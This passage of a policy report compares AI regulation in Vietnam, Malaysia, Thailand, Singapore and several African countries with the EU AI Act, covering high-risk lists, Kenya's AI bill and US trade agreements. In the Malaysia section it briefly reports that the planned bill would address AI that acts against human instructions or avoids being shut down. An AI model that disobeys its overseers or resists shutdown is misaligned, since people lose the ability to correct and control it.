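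Victims may be better off in Vietnam than in the EU. If a surgical robot on the high-risk list injures a patient, the hospital must pay compensation even if it followed every rule, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The only exceptions are force majeure, such as a natural disaster, and harm that the victim caused entirely and on purpose. This provision looks much closer to liability without fault, although Baker McKenzie calls Vietnam's approach fault-based. The AI Act has no similar provision, and the European Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

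Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads both the promotion and the regulation of AI, with help from other ministries and the provinces. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently. Vietnam's data protection regulator is also a ministry, the one that runs the police.

### Two lists of high-risk systems

Vietnam's duties for high-risk AI apply only to the 46 systems on the prime minister's list, 31 of them in transport, so how much the law protects people depends on which systems are listed.

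Twenty-five of the transport entries concern airports and aircraft. They include systems that clear aircraft to land, order refuelling and look for debris on a runway. The EU leaves most aviation AI to its aviation safety laws, so more than half of Vietnam's list concerns systems that the AI Act's high-risk rules barely cover. Vietnam's list overlaps with the EU's Annex III on traffic signals and water supply.

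Vietnam's list has no entries for employment, migration, elections or general policing. One entry covers systems that detect violations at transport hubs and major public infrastructure, and the law excludes AI used solely for defence and security.

The strangely detailed airport entries suggest that each ministry proposed systems from its own field. One entry covers only public services "within the scope of responsibility of the Ministry of Construction", which took over transport in 2025. If ministries did propose the entries this way, the list could easily have left out uses that no ministry pushed for.

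The lists also differ in how they treat human review. In LuatVietnam's translation, at least 32 of the 46 entries on Vietnam's list apply only if the system acts without a person's approval, confirmation or supervision. Software that recommends an aircraft's route to a controller is not high-risk, but software that issues the instruction itself is. In the EU, a CV screener remains high-risk even if a recruiter can override it. Vietnam's approach is closer to the GDPR's rule on important decisions that software makes alone than to the AI Act.

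This makes some sense, because a mistake is more dangerous if nobody can stop it. But people often accept a computer's recommendation without much thought, particularly when they have hundreds of cases to review. A Vietnamese provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by adding an approval step, even if the approver doesn't examine anything.

#### Hiring, credit and exams

Three common uses of AI show how much the choice of list matters.

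| System | EU | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| CV screener that ranks applicants | High-risk | Not on the list |
| Credit scoring for consumers | High-risk | High-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer approves it, and the loan exceeds a set amount |
| Automated exam marking | High-risk | High-risk if the marks are official and the exam is part of the national education system |

The hiring-software firm in Ho Chi Minh City must therefore meet the full list of duties for applicants in Munich, but none of the high-risk duties for applicants at home. If its product includes a chatbot that interviews candidates, the firm must tell them they are talking to a machine and notify the ministry. Vietnam does not require it to test whether the product scores women lower than men. The non-discrimination principle in Article 4 still applies, but Vietnam has not turned it into a check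 the firm must pass.

Vietnam's rule would treat credit software as high-risk only if it decides on loans above an amount set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, and no employee approves them. Such loans are probably rare. If a bank in Hanoi uses software to score home loan applicants and an officer signs off each decision, the software is not high-risk, even if the officer always follows the score. A lending app that approves or rejects small loans with no officer could also fall outside the rule if its loans are below the set amount. In the EU, both systems would be high-risk whatever the size of the loan.

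EU and Vietnamese rules come closest to matching on exam marking. Both would classify a system that marks a national school exam as high-risk and let the provider do the assessment. A private language school's own tests would probably fall outside Vietnam's list.

The rules also differ more sharply on education. The EU bans systems that infer pupils' emotions in class, except for medical or safety reasons. Vietnam classifies systems that monitor learners using "personal emotional data" as high-risk and lets the provider carry out the assessment, so a company could sell a classroom camera there that would be illegal in the EU.

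#### When the duties begin

Providers of listed systems already running on 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Systems launched in the following six months also have until 1 March 2027. So no listed system had reached its deadline in December 2026, although the ministry can already suspend one that could cause serious damage.

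The duties in Vietnam's AI law will take effect months before the EU's. The National Assembly passed the law three weeks after the European Commission proposed delaying its own high-risk rules, and it kept to an early start even after an American industry association asked for more time. Vietnamese airports and banks may therefore be the first companies legally required to meet duties like those in the EU AI Act.

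### National infrastructure and sovereignty

Much of Vietnam's law is about building an AI industry. Chapter III, on infrastructure and sovereignty, has no counterpart in the AI Act. The state must invest in computing power, shared data, and language models for Vietnamese and the country's minority languages, and set up a national database for training and testing AI.

Article 16 could affect foreign suppliers as much as the high-risk rules do. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if they are on a list issued by the prime minister. A European company whose hospital software meets every requirement of the EU AI Act might still have to move it to servers in that network. Private companies can own part of the infrastructure, so the servers need not be state-owned, and the effect will depend on how long the list is.

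Other chapters of Vietnam's law create a national AI fund, provide vouchers for computing power and help small firms with the cost of conformity assessments. The AI Act also offers help to small companies, but the EU funds most of its AI investment through separate programmes. Both laws provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. In Vietnam, the authorities can reduce or waive a company's duties after a successful trial.

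### The other governments

#### Malaysia

Malaysia is the country most likely to pass the region's next comprehensive AI law. On 10 July 2026, its National AI Office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill and gave the public three weeks to respond. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) list three main elements: a central AI authority working with existing sector regulators, a set of national principles, and duties that depend on risk. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) adds that the bill is meant to cover AI systems throughout their life, including AI built into other products.

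Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in October that the bill would come early in 2027. High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). These requirements resemble the EU's, but other plans differ. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports that Gobind said the bill would deal with AI that acts against human instructions or avoids being shut down. In the EU, this concern applies mainly to providers of the most powerful models. In November he described mandatory responses to risks such as children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions, an incident reporting system, and a Malaysian AI Safety Institute to test systems and develop standards (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*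 (2026)).

Newswav's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* reports that Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the country's AI governance bill may differ from Western practice, which he thinks gives too little weight to moral questions. The government has not yet published the bill, so it is unclear whether this will affect the duties it imposes or only its preamble.

#### Thailand

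Thailand's proposed AI rules have moved away from the EU's approach. A 2022 draft decree sorted AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk categories, much like those in the European Commission's proposal. In 2025 Thailand's electronic transactions agency consulted on new principles that would leave sector regulators to decide what to prohibit or treat as high-risk. Thailand had not passed an AI law by September 2026.

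#### Indonesia and the Philippines

Indonesia has chosen to govern AI through presidential regulations, which rank below statutes and cannot create criminal offences. According to *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026), two of these, one on an AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, were waiting for the president's signature in September 2026. Indonesia's financial regulator has also published guidance on AI for banks.

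Members of the Philippine Congress have introduced several AI bills, some of which would create a national AI authority. None is known to have passed, so the Manila firm with the CV screener still has no Philippine AI law to follow, though the country's data protection act applies to its applicants' data.

#### Singapore

Singapore has no general AI law and has not announced plans for one. It relies on existing laws, a few narrow new ones and extensive guidance. In 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. In January 2025 its parliament passed a workplace fairness law against discrimination in hiring. Once that law is in force, an employer will be responsible for a discriminatory decision whether it came from a manager or CV-screening software.

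Kashyap uses banking to show how the guidance works. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses banks, reviewed how some of them managed AI and published good practices. A bank that follows them knows which AI systems it uses, tests them before and after launch, and requires suppliers to tell it when a model changes. The authority cannot fine a bank for departing from the paper, but its inspectors can consider the bank's practices when they judge its risks, and few banks want more scrutiny from the authority.

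A borrower in Singapore may therefore get a better-tested credit decision than one in Hanoi, although Vietnam has an AI law and Singapore doesn't. The guidance affects banks because a regulator already supervises them. It would do less for job applicants rejected by a recruitment start-up that no sector regulator licenses.

### Brussels effect or selective adaptation

Baker McKenzie's lawyers call Vietnam's law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", citing its risk tiers and EU-like concepts. Han-Wei Liu, a law professor at Singapore Management University, disagrees with strong versions of that view. Liu's 2026 paper, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026), compares Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. The four countries agree with the EU on principles but differ sharply on scope, risk classification, institutions, liability and sandboxes,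 and none reproduces the EU framework. Liu calls this selective adaptation and finds that the ASEAN guides mostly match principles from the OECD, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum.

The two sides are partly describing different levels of adoption.

| Country | Instrument in December 2026 | What it shares with the EU's law |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law, decree and list in force | Much of the wording and some of the duties |
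| Malaysia | Bill expected in early 2027 | Risk-based duties, as a proposal |
| Thailand | Draft | Some wording, less than in 2022 |
| Indonesia | Two regulations last reported unsigned | Little visible so far |
| Philippines | Bills in Congress | Nothing in force |
| Singapore | Existing laws and guidance | Shared principles only |

The lawyers are right about the wording of Vietnam's rules. The definitions of provider and deployer, the risk tiers and the earlier draft's systemic-risk rules all suggest EU influence. But Liu has the better case on duties. Vietnam's law leaves out hiring, most credit scoring and all general-purpose models, so it imposes far fewer duties than the AI Act, and many of those it does impose fall on airports. Baker McKenzie's own comparison lists many of these differences.

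Vietnam's institutions are mostly not yet operating. The ministry has legal powers, but its portal and assessment guidance were still unavailable in June. Little enforcement is possible before the first deadlines pass in 2027, and the government cannot impose fines without a penalty decree.

Bradford's account doesn't fit how the law came about either, because exporters are not known to have lobbied for it. The government copied what it found useful, an example of Greenleaf's second effect, in which legislatures copy EU law.

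Observers also disagree about how much influence the region has over the rules it adopts. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* warns that ASEAN hardly takes part as a bloc in global talks on AI and could end up receiving norms written elsewhere. Liu describes ASEAN's members as actively choosing and combining ideas. Vietnam's record supports Liu, since its legislators considered a draft that contained most of the EU's structure and took much of it out.

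Liu also argues that passing an AI act is not a reliable measure of a country's ability to govern AI, citing Singapore as an example. But Singapore has well-funded regulators and extensive rules for many sectors, which its neighbours mostly lack. Relying on existing law in Indonesia or the Philippines would leave many AI systems unchecked, so Singapore's success does not show that they can do without an AI law.

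## What African governments have adopted

The African Union approved its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, two weeks before the AI Act entered into force. The strategy covers skills, data, investment and farming as well as regulation. It does not bind member states, according to *Sub-Saharan Africa*, a survey by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI).

### What the strategy recommends

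The section on regulation in the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) names the AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as examples of good practice. The legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025) point out in *Strategy as Governance* that Canada never passed its act and Britain has not formally introduced a regulation. The AI Act was therefore the only one of the three that a ministry could have copied into law.

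The strategy does not recommend copying it, though. It asks governments to start by making sure their existing laws work, such as data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity laws. It then asks them to look for gaps, for example in how they buy AI systems or approve AI for hospitals. The strategy favours "risk-based" regulation but lists no banned practices, high-risk uses or penalties.

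It also proposes a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems with major effects on African societies. The AI Act requires no such permit, since it lets companies build powerful models and then places duties on them. The African Union also promised model legislation for its members to adapt. Neither the board nor the model law seems to exist yet.

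One reason may be that the strategy was also meant for use in negotiations at the United Nations. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, told ministers that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" there. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that drafters wrote most of the strategy in a few months to have it ready in time for the negotiations. In their view, it leaves governments without a shared African model, which encourages them to look for one abroad.

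### How many countries have acted

The OECD case study *AI governance in Africa*, which has information up to April 2026, lists 17 African countries that have adopted a national AI strategy, counting Zimbabwe once although it appears twice. The number depends on what counts as an adopted strategy. The list omits Morocco, which has an AI roadmap, and includes Algeria, whose strategy Buza and Taha (2026) describe as a draft in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*.

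No African country appears to have a general AI law in force, but at least six have an AI bill or are drafting one: Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Morocco, Algeria and Namibia.

Several governments have chosen ethical principles or new agencies instead. Libya's Government of National Unity announced an ethics charter and a strategy of 35 initiatives in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*). Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter in November (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June. Ethiopia has had a dedicated AI institution since at least 2022, although the headline of Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* calls Rwanda's the first in Africa.

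### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Kenya's bill shows most clearly what an African legislature might take from the EU, because its full text is public. Karen Nyamu, a ruling-party senator, sponsored it, so it did not come from a ministry. The Senate published it on 19 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, the High Court issued an order on a petition arguing that Kenya lacked safeguards for high-risk AI, according to iAfrica, a news site.

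TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes the bill as borrowing heavily from the EU's AI Act. The bill's text, which the Kenyan law firm Oraro reproduces with comments in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, supports this as far as vocabulary goes. It defines a provider almost exactly as the AI Act does, as someone who "develops an artificial intelligence system or has it developed" and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority, excluding personal use, as in the AI Act. The four risk tiers are "unacceptable", "high", "limited" and "minimal", the usual labels for the AI Act's tiers.

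The rules attached to these words are quite different.

| Subject | AI Act | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Nine specific practices | Whatever the regulations class as "unacceptable risk" |
| High-risk systems | Specific uses in eight areas, plus safety components of products | Systems in "critical sectors", including agriculture, finance and health |
| Check before use | Conformity assessment by the provider or an outside body | Risk assessment and human rights impact assessment by the provider or deployer |
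| Records | Logs for at least six months | Inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years |
| General-purpose models | Own set of duties | No separate duties |
| Effects on jobs | No assessment of job losses | Assessment of job losses, and retraining |
| Main supervisor | National authorities and the AI Office | AI Commissioner |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) and two years in prison |

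**Bans.** The bill does not name any prohibited systems. The Commissioner would recommend categories and the minister responsible for technology would turn them into regulations, so police could use live facial recognition until the minister prohibited it. The regulations could also allow exceptions. The closest the bill comes to a ban is making it an offence to create or spread AI-generated images or recordings of people without their explicit consent, if this causes or is likely to cause harm. The offence applies whatever tier the system is in, and partly overlaps with the EU's new ban on non-consensual sexual images.

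The AI Act's list of high-risk systems is based on specific uses, such as ranking job applicants, while Kenya's bill lists whole sectors. A phone app that helps farmers recognise cassava disease is not high-risk in the EU, but it might be under Kenya's bill because agriculture is on the list. The bill's definitions clause mentions "significant risks" and leaves the details to regulations, so a minister could have narrowed the category. A start-up reading the bill in 2026 could not have known whether that would happen.

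Under Kenya's bill, an employer in Nairobi that bought a CV-screening tool would be a deployer of a high-risk system, and would need a risk assessment and a human rights impact assessment before using it. An ordinary private employer in the EU doesn't have to assess how such a tool affects fundamental rights. The Kenyan employer might also have to keep records of the training data, which its supplier is unlikely to hand over. The bill has no rule for dividing the work between the two companies. If the tool was likely to affect jobs in the company, perhaps by replacing recruiters, the employer would also have to assess the job losses and help with retraining.

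However, the provider would not need a declaration of conformity or anything like the CE marking. Providers of high-risk systems would send the Commissioner a compliance report every year, and the public could read the non-confidential parts.

The bill would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The president would choose the Commissioner from three candidates, with parliament's approval. The office could enter premises after reasonable notice, inspect systems and data, order companies to comply and summon witnesses. It would also keep a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use. In the EU, by contrast, most providers enter their own systems in a central database. Oraro warns that the office could clash with the data protection commissioner and suggests dividing their roles clearly.

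**Penalties.** Deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment, or failing to assess job losses, could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and did too little to prevent it would also be guilty. Techweez, a Kenyan technology site, reported turnover-based fines and a separate AI Authority, but the published text includes neither. The Commissioner could impose administrative fines in amounts set by regulations, so a turnover-based fine might have come later.

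The drafting is also careless in places. The offences are in clause 35, but the penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which deals with public bodies. The bill makes it an offence to breach the Commissioner's ethical guidelines if the breach leads to bias or harm, although Oraro describes the guidelines as non-binding.

#### The committee's rejection

The Senate's committee on information and communication technology was due to report by 2 May 2026 (Parliament of Kenya, 2026, *Bill Digest*). In October it opposed the bill, arguing that the fines, the risk of prison and the constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee also thought that AI legislation should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI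 Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

The complaint about heavy duties is well founded. Ngugi notes that most Kenyan AI start-ups adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. All four fall within the bill's high-risk sectors. The European Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk, but Kenya's bill could have covered most of the country's start-ups. The drafters replaced the EU's list of high-risk uses with a shorter list of sectors, which made the category much broader and, in this respect, the bill harder on Kenyan companies than an exact copy would have been.

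The committee's argument about penalties is weaker. Oraro called the penalties reasonable and proportionate, even though its clients presumably include companies that would face them. A $39,000 fine would hurt a start-up but not Google. Prison for a missing assessment does seem harsh, but the Senate could have fixed all this with amendments.

The EU also set out its policy before proposing a law. It published an AI strategy in 2018 and ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act only in 2021. Kenya went from strategy to bill in about a year.

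The committee's recommendation is not formally final. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on Mzalendo's site tracking Kenya's parliament, lists the bill at second reading with no recorded vote.

#### What Kenya has instead

Kenya's draft policy on AI and emerging technologies was out for public consultation in July 2026, according to Buza and Taha. The country also has an AI strategy for 2025–2030 and a roadmap for carrying it out. None of these documents creates duties for companies.

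The Kenyan government has also been changing its cybercrime law. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Raymond Omollo, a senior security official, was worried about manipulated content before the next general election.

That leaves the Data Protection Act as the main protection. It has worked at least once against a company that uses AI. A study that Yilma and Wodajo summarise found that Worldcoin, a digital identity project that scanned Kenyans' irises, had broken the act several times, but that regulators had trouble enforcing the rules on processing and deleting the data. The act's rules on automated decisions cover only those that software makes alone, so the act would not help a job applicant whom a biased CV screener ranked low if a recruiter made the final decision.

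### The other drafts

#### Ethiopia

Ethiopia's August 2025 draft AI Development and Regulation Proclamation is second only to Kenya's in how closely it follows the AI Act's approach. Yilma and Wodajo, who obtained a copy, report that it sorts AI systems by risk, prohibits some of them and sets criminal penalties. The draft grew out of a 2024 national AI policy whose text describes it as a foundation for later laws. The government had put the draft forward by June 2026, but there is no sign that parliament has passed it.

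The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute is drafting the law and would enforce it. The institute also develops and sells AI products and helps the police with crimes that involve AI. A start-up in Addis Ababa could therefore be regulated by a competitor. The Ethiopian draft does not seem to share the EU AI Act's requirement that national authorities be impartial.

#### Nigeria

Nigeria has several AI bills but shows little sign of following a European model. Its National AI Strategy, published in September 2025, refers to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the American AI Risk Management Framework and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. One bill in the Senate would create a National AI Commission. Two in the House of Representatives would set up a regulatory authority and rules for developing and using AI. A broader bill on the digital economy passed its first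 reading in July 2024 but was still before parliament two years later. AlgeriaTech, a trade site, nonetheless considers Nigeria the furthest along in Africa because of that bill.

Nigeria's sector regulators have moved faster. In June 2025 the central bank adopted standards for anti-money-laundering software that require independent experts to check AI models every year for accuracy, fairness and bias, among other things. The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so on this point Nigerian rules are stricter than European ones. Under a new code, the telecoms regulator requires internet providers to notify it before they use AI to manage their networks or deal with customers. This is closer to Singapore's approach than to the EU's, although the Nigerian rules are binding.

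#### Morocco

Morocco is the North African country most likely to follow the EU. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker, *Parliamentary actions AI policy*, lists it among the countries whose legislation the AI Act's risk-based approach has influenced. Morocco's proposals would create a regulatory agency, but parliament had not passed any by late 2025, and in June 2026 Yilma and Mutung'u still described the country as considering the idea. The EU is by far Morocco's largest trading partner, so its government has a stronger commercial reason to use European terms than Kenya's or Ethiopia's. There is no public evidence that Moroccan exporters asked the government to do so.

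#### Egypt

Egypt, which chaired the African Union's working group on AI, endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2021. It published a charter for responsible AI in 2023 and has since added a national AI governance framework and a second AI strategy, for 2025–2030. The government is considering an AI law, but no draft appears to be public, so it is too early to say how much of the law would come from the EU.

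#### South Africa

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April (Whitehead 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). Whitehead's op-ed *South Africa's Draft national AI policy*, published five days before the withdrawal, called the draft a turning point for organisations that use AI. South Africa still had no agreed AI policy in November, when officials working on the new version told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it. Some members of parliament were considering a dedicated AI act (Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

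### Should African countries copy the EU?

In a June 2026 article on allAfrica, Yilma and Mutung'u raise two objections to laws like Kenya's and Ethiopia's. They expect many to go unenforced, as data protection laws have, and they think European rules assume conditions that most African countries lack.

The worry about enforcement also applies to AI strategies, because some governments never set up or funded the bodies their strategies promised. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) similarly found that governments often mention ethics in policy documents but rarely turn it into binding rules. If a bill created an office without securing its budget, that office would probably also go unfunded or never be set up.

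This is a strong argument against passing any AI law without funding, since even an entirely African statute would need engineers and inspectors. It counts against the EU's model in particular only where that model needs more of them, as its high-risk rules do.

The argument about different conditions is harder to answer. Yilma and Mutung'u write that European laws suit mature markets with well-resourced regulators and consumers who know their rights. They would start instead by asking what AI is doing in a country: which companies hold the data, how public agencies use the software, and who suffers when it fails. One of their examples is the content moderation software that social networks use to find hate speech, which performs poorly in African languages. Another study that Yilma and Wodajo summarise tested AI on hate speech in Ethiopia, where ethnic tension makes a missed post dangerous,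 and found the same weakness.

The AI Act would do little about this even if Ethiopia copied every word, because its high-risk list does not include content moderation. The EU covers that in a separate law, the Digital Services Act. A government that copies only the AI Act therefore gets a list based on European concerns that leaves out the risks the EU regulates through other laws.

In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) calls the African Union's strategy and the Moroccan and Nigerian initiatives "regulatory mimicry" that repeats colonial hierarchies. Nigeria's strategy mostly cites the United Nations, the United States and Britain, so it would be an odd example of copying the EU. Effoduh also argues that outside models leave little room for African legal traditions, an objection that applies whichever outsider a government copied.

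#### The case for a familiar model

A ministry with few lawyers can adapt an existing law much faster than it can write a new one. Copying also helps foreign companies, which find familiar rules easier to follow. If Kenya defines a provider as the EU does, a German software company knows which duties apply to it and can reuse its European risk assessment there.

Under Kenya's bill, most of that benefit would have disappeared. The German company would still have needed a human rights impact assessment, five years of records, annual reports and perhaps a study of job losses. The shared definitions would have saved it little more than some legal advice. Copying helps foreign companies most when the duties match and the local regulator accepts their European paperwork, and the bill provided for neither.

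Companies with European owners don't necessarily want EU-style rules in Africa either. In October 2026, Vodacom, a South African phone company majority-owned by Britain's Vodafone, published a paper with the law firm Bowmans that argued for phased rules designed around Africa's own conditions (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation*). Vodafone has large businesses in the EU and must follow the AI Act there, so under the Brussels effect it would be expected to favour similar laws elsewhere.

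The OECD suggests that governments use risk-based rules but first strengthen their existing data protection, consumer and sector laws, because better enforcement may achieve more than a new institution. The African Union gave similar advice in 2024. This approach would suit banking in Nigeria, where the central bank already inspects banks, but it would leave a gap in hiring, which has no comparable regulator.

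### European money and advice

European governments and the EU fund some of Africa's work on AI policy. If this aid spreads the AI Act, the countries that received the most should have drafts that most resemble the Act. The record is incomplete, but it does not show that pattern.

| Country | European help with AI | How close its texts are to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Germany's development agency supported its 2023 AI policy | No draft law |
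| Ghana | The same agency supported its AI strategy | No draft law |
| Nigeria | Danish agreement with €12 million of investment; talks with the European Commission on science | Several bills; strategy cites other models |
| Kenya | French and British support for a regional workshop | Bill close in wording |
| Ethiopia | No known help with the draft | Draft close in approach |

Kenya fits the theory best, because it had also been in talks with the European Commission on data protection since 2024. But the government held those talks, while a senator wrote the bill. The workshop took place in Nairobi in March 2026, a month after the bill came out. Ethiopia's draft resembles the EU's rules but has no obvious European sponsor. Rwanda and Ghana had early German help and produced strategies.

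Five countries are too few to rule out an effect, and help such as training officials or sharing a template can work without showing up in a budget. Other outside bodies also advised on the continental strategy. The OECD hosted the strategy's drafters for a dialogue in March 2024, and UNESCO gave technical support.

The advice has not always favoured EU-style laws either. The OECD, France's development agency and the British government organised the Nairobi workshop, which officials from 12 African countries attended. The OECD's case study, which draws on the workshop, concludes that governments do not need to adopt comprehensive AI legislation immediately. Seven months later, Kenya's Senate committee took a similar position, though there is no evidence that the workshop influenced it.

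Funding regulators might spread European practice more than helping them draft rules. Shehu and Onunwa describe ambitious African frameworks that lack the institutions and money to sustain them. Kenya's bill would have let the Commissioner's office accept grants and donations. A European donor could then have paid for the office's first engineers and perhaps trained them in European methods, but it could also have ended the grant after three years.

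## Pressure from the United States, China and industry

The EU is only one of several outside influences on AI rules in Southeast Asia and Africa. The United States, China and large technology companies all have interests there, and international bodies offer texts that ministries can borrow. Any of these influences could explain why a law resembles the AI Act or departs from it.

### Risk tiers without Brussels

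Risk tiers are weak evidence that a law came from the EU, because nearly every text on AI governance ties precautions to risk. A drafter in Accra could arrive at a "high-risk" category without having read the AI Act. The OECD's AI principles, which governments agreed in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, call for companies to manage risk throughout a system's life. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics calls on governments to introduce impact assessments. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance suggests sorting AI systems by category and level.

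Even some of the bans may have sources other than the EU. UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, so a country that bans social scoring may be acting on that agreement.

The legal category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" comes from the AI Act, so its appearance in Vietnam's first draft is much better evidence of EU influence. South Korea also places safety duties on models trained with enormous computing power, but it does not use this category.

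Vietnam's government has named more than one model for its AI law. According to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025), the law's safeguards for high-risk systems draw on the EU and South Korea, while its measures to promote AI resemble Japan's. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no fines and mostly organises state support for research and use. Vietnam's AI fund and vouchers for start-ups are therefore closer to Japan's approach than to the EU's.

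UNESCO also helps countries assess their laws, skills and infrastructure against its recommendation on AI ethics, and gives them advice that they can ignore. Indonesia and Morocco are among the countries that have published their results.

The Council of Europe's AI convention would legally require states that ratify it to assess AI's risks to human rights and give people a way to complain. States outside Europe can join, and the United States and Japan have signed, but no government in Southeast Asia or Africa is known to have done so.

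### The American trade agreements

The United States signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia and Cambodia on 26 October 2025 and with Indonesia on 19 February 2026. The three countries accepted limits on their own rules in return for lower tariffs than Washington had threatened. The texts are in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* and *Indonesia* (2026). The agreements' main articles do not mention AI, but several would affect AI rules.

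| Clause | Would stop the country from | Would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of goods | Demanding an extra local check on an American product that meets American or international requirements | Checks on software that customers use over the internet |
| Equal treatment | Singling out American digital products for stricter duties | The same duties for every provider |
| Market entry | Making an American company hand over source code, or use a particular technology, before it can do business | Demanding source code for a specific investigation |
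| Digital trade agreements | Signing one that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" without contacting Washington first | Copying the AI Act into national law |
| Data storage (Indonesia's annex) | Making American companies store or process data in Indonesia | Data protection duties wherever the data is |

Malaysia could apply all the AI Act's provider duties to software such as CV screeners without breaking its agreement with the United States, as long as Malaysian companies had the same duties. If Malaysia passes its AI bill and the agreement takes effect, an American company selling CV screeners there would still have to test them, document them and provide for human oversight. A footnote to the agreement confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. The regulator could also ask for source code when investigating a complaint. The AI Act itself gives European authorities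 only limited access to source code, as a last resort.

For physical products, however, Malaysia could not demand a further AI assessment before admitting an American surgical robot that met American requirements, though it could demand one for a German robot. *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, describes this part of the agreement as aligning standards "where possible", but the article itself uses "shall".

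Indonesia's annex goes further on medical devices, requiring the country to accept clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence for devices made in the United States. The agreement would therefore give Indonesian importers an alternative to the CE mark, which is probably the most direct route for the AI Act's high-risk rules to spread.

Another Indonesian clause forbids new barriers that treat American service companies worse than companies from any other country. If Indonesia let companies with a European AI certificate skip a local check, it might have to offer American companies an equivalent shortcut.

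#### Data protection and the news

Indonesia's digital annex shows how specific such clauses can become. *Communications Ministry denies sharing citizens' data with US* (Oktafian, 2026) reports that Indonesia agreed to recognise American data protection as "adequate" under Indonesian law. The EU uses much the same test in its adequacy decisions, so the United States would benefit from a European idea that Indonesia had put into its own law. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told parliament that the United States would still have to go through a formal assessment, but it is hard to see how officials could fail it when their government had already promised the result.

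The annex also stops Indonesia from requiring American platforms to support local news organisations through licences or profit sharing. According to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty media control* (2026), many people think this conflicts with a 2024 presidential regulation on platforms and journalism. American negotiators can evidently target a particular digital rule, but no clause known so far targets risk tiers or conformity assessment for AI software.

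#### Which agreements are in force

The Malaysian and Indonesian agreements do not appear to be in force. Malaysia had not ratified its agreement by June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Indonesia's takes effect 90 days after both governments certify they have finished their domestic procedures, and the law firm DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal* says Indonesia has not done so. Cambodia's needs only a written notice from each side, but it is unclear whether both have sent one.

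Thailand and Vietnam are further behind. Thailand and the United States announced on 17 November 2026 that their talks were nearly complete, but published no terms, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026). Vietnam was still negotiating, and business representatives hoped for a deal in December, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). If Vietnam accepted clauses like Indonesia's, it could probably keep its risk tiers, but it would be less likely to keep its rule that important AI applications must run on national infrastructure.

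The United States may end its trade agreement with Malaysia or Indonesia and restore the tariffs it announced in April 2025 if that country signs another trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests. But on 20 February 2026, a day after Indonesia signed its agreement with the United States, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose those tariffs did not authorise them.

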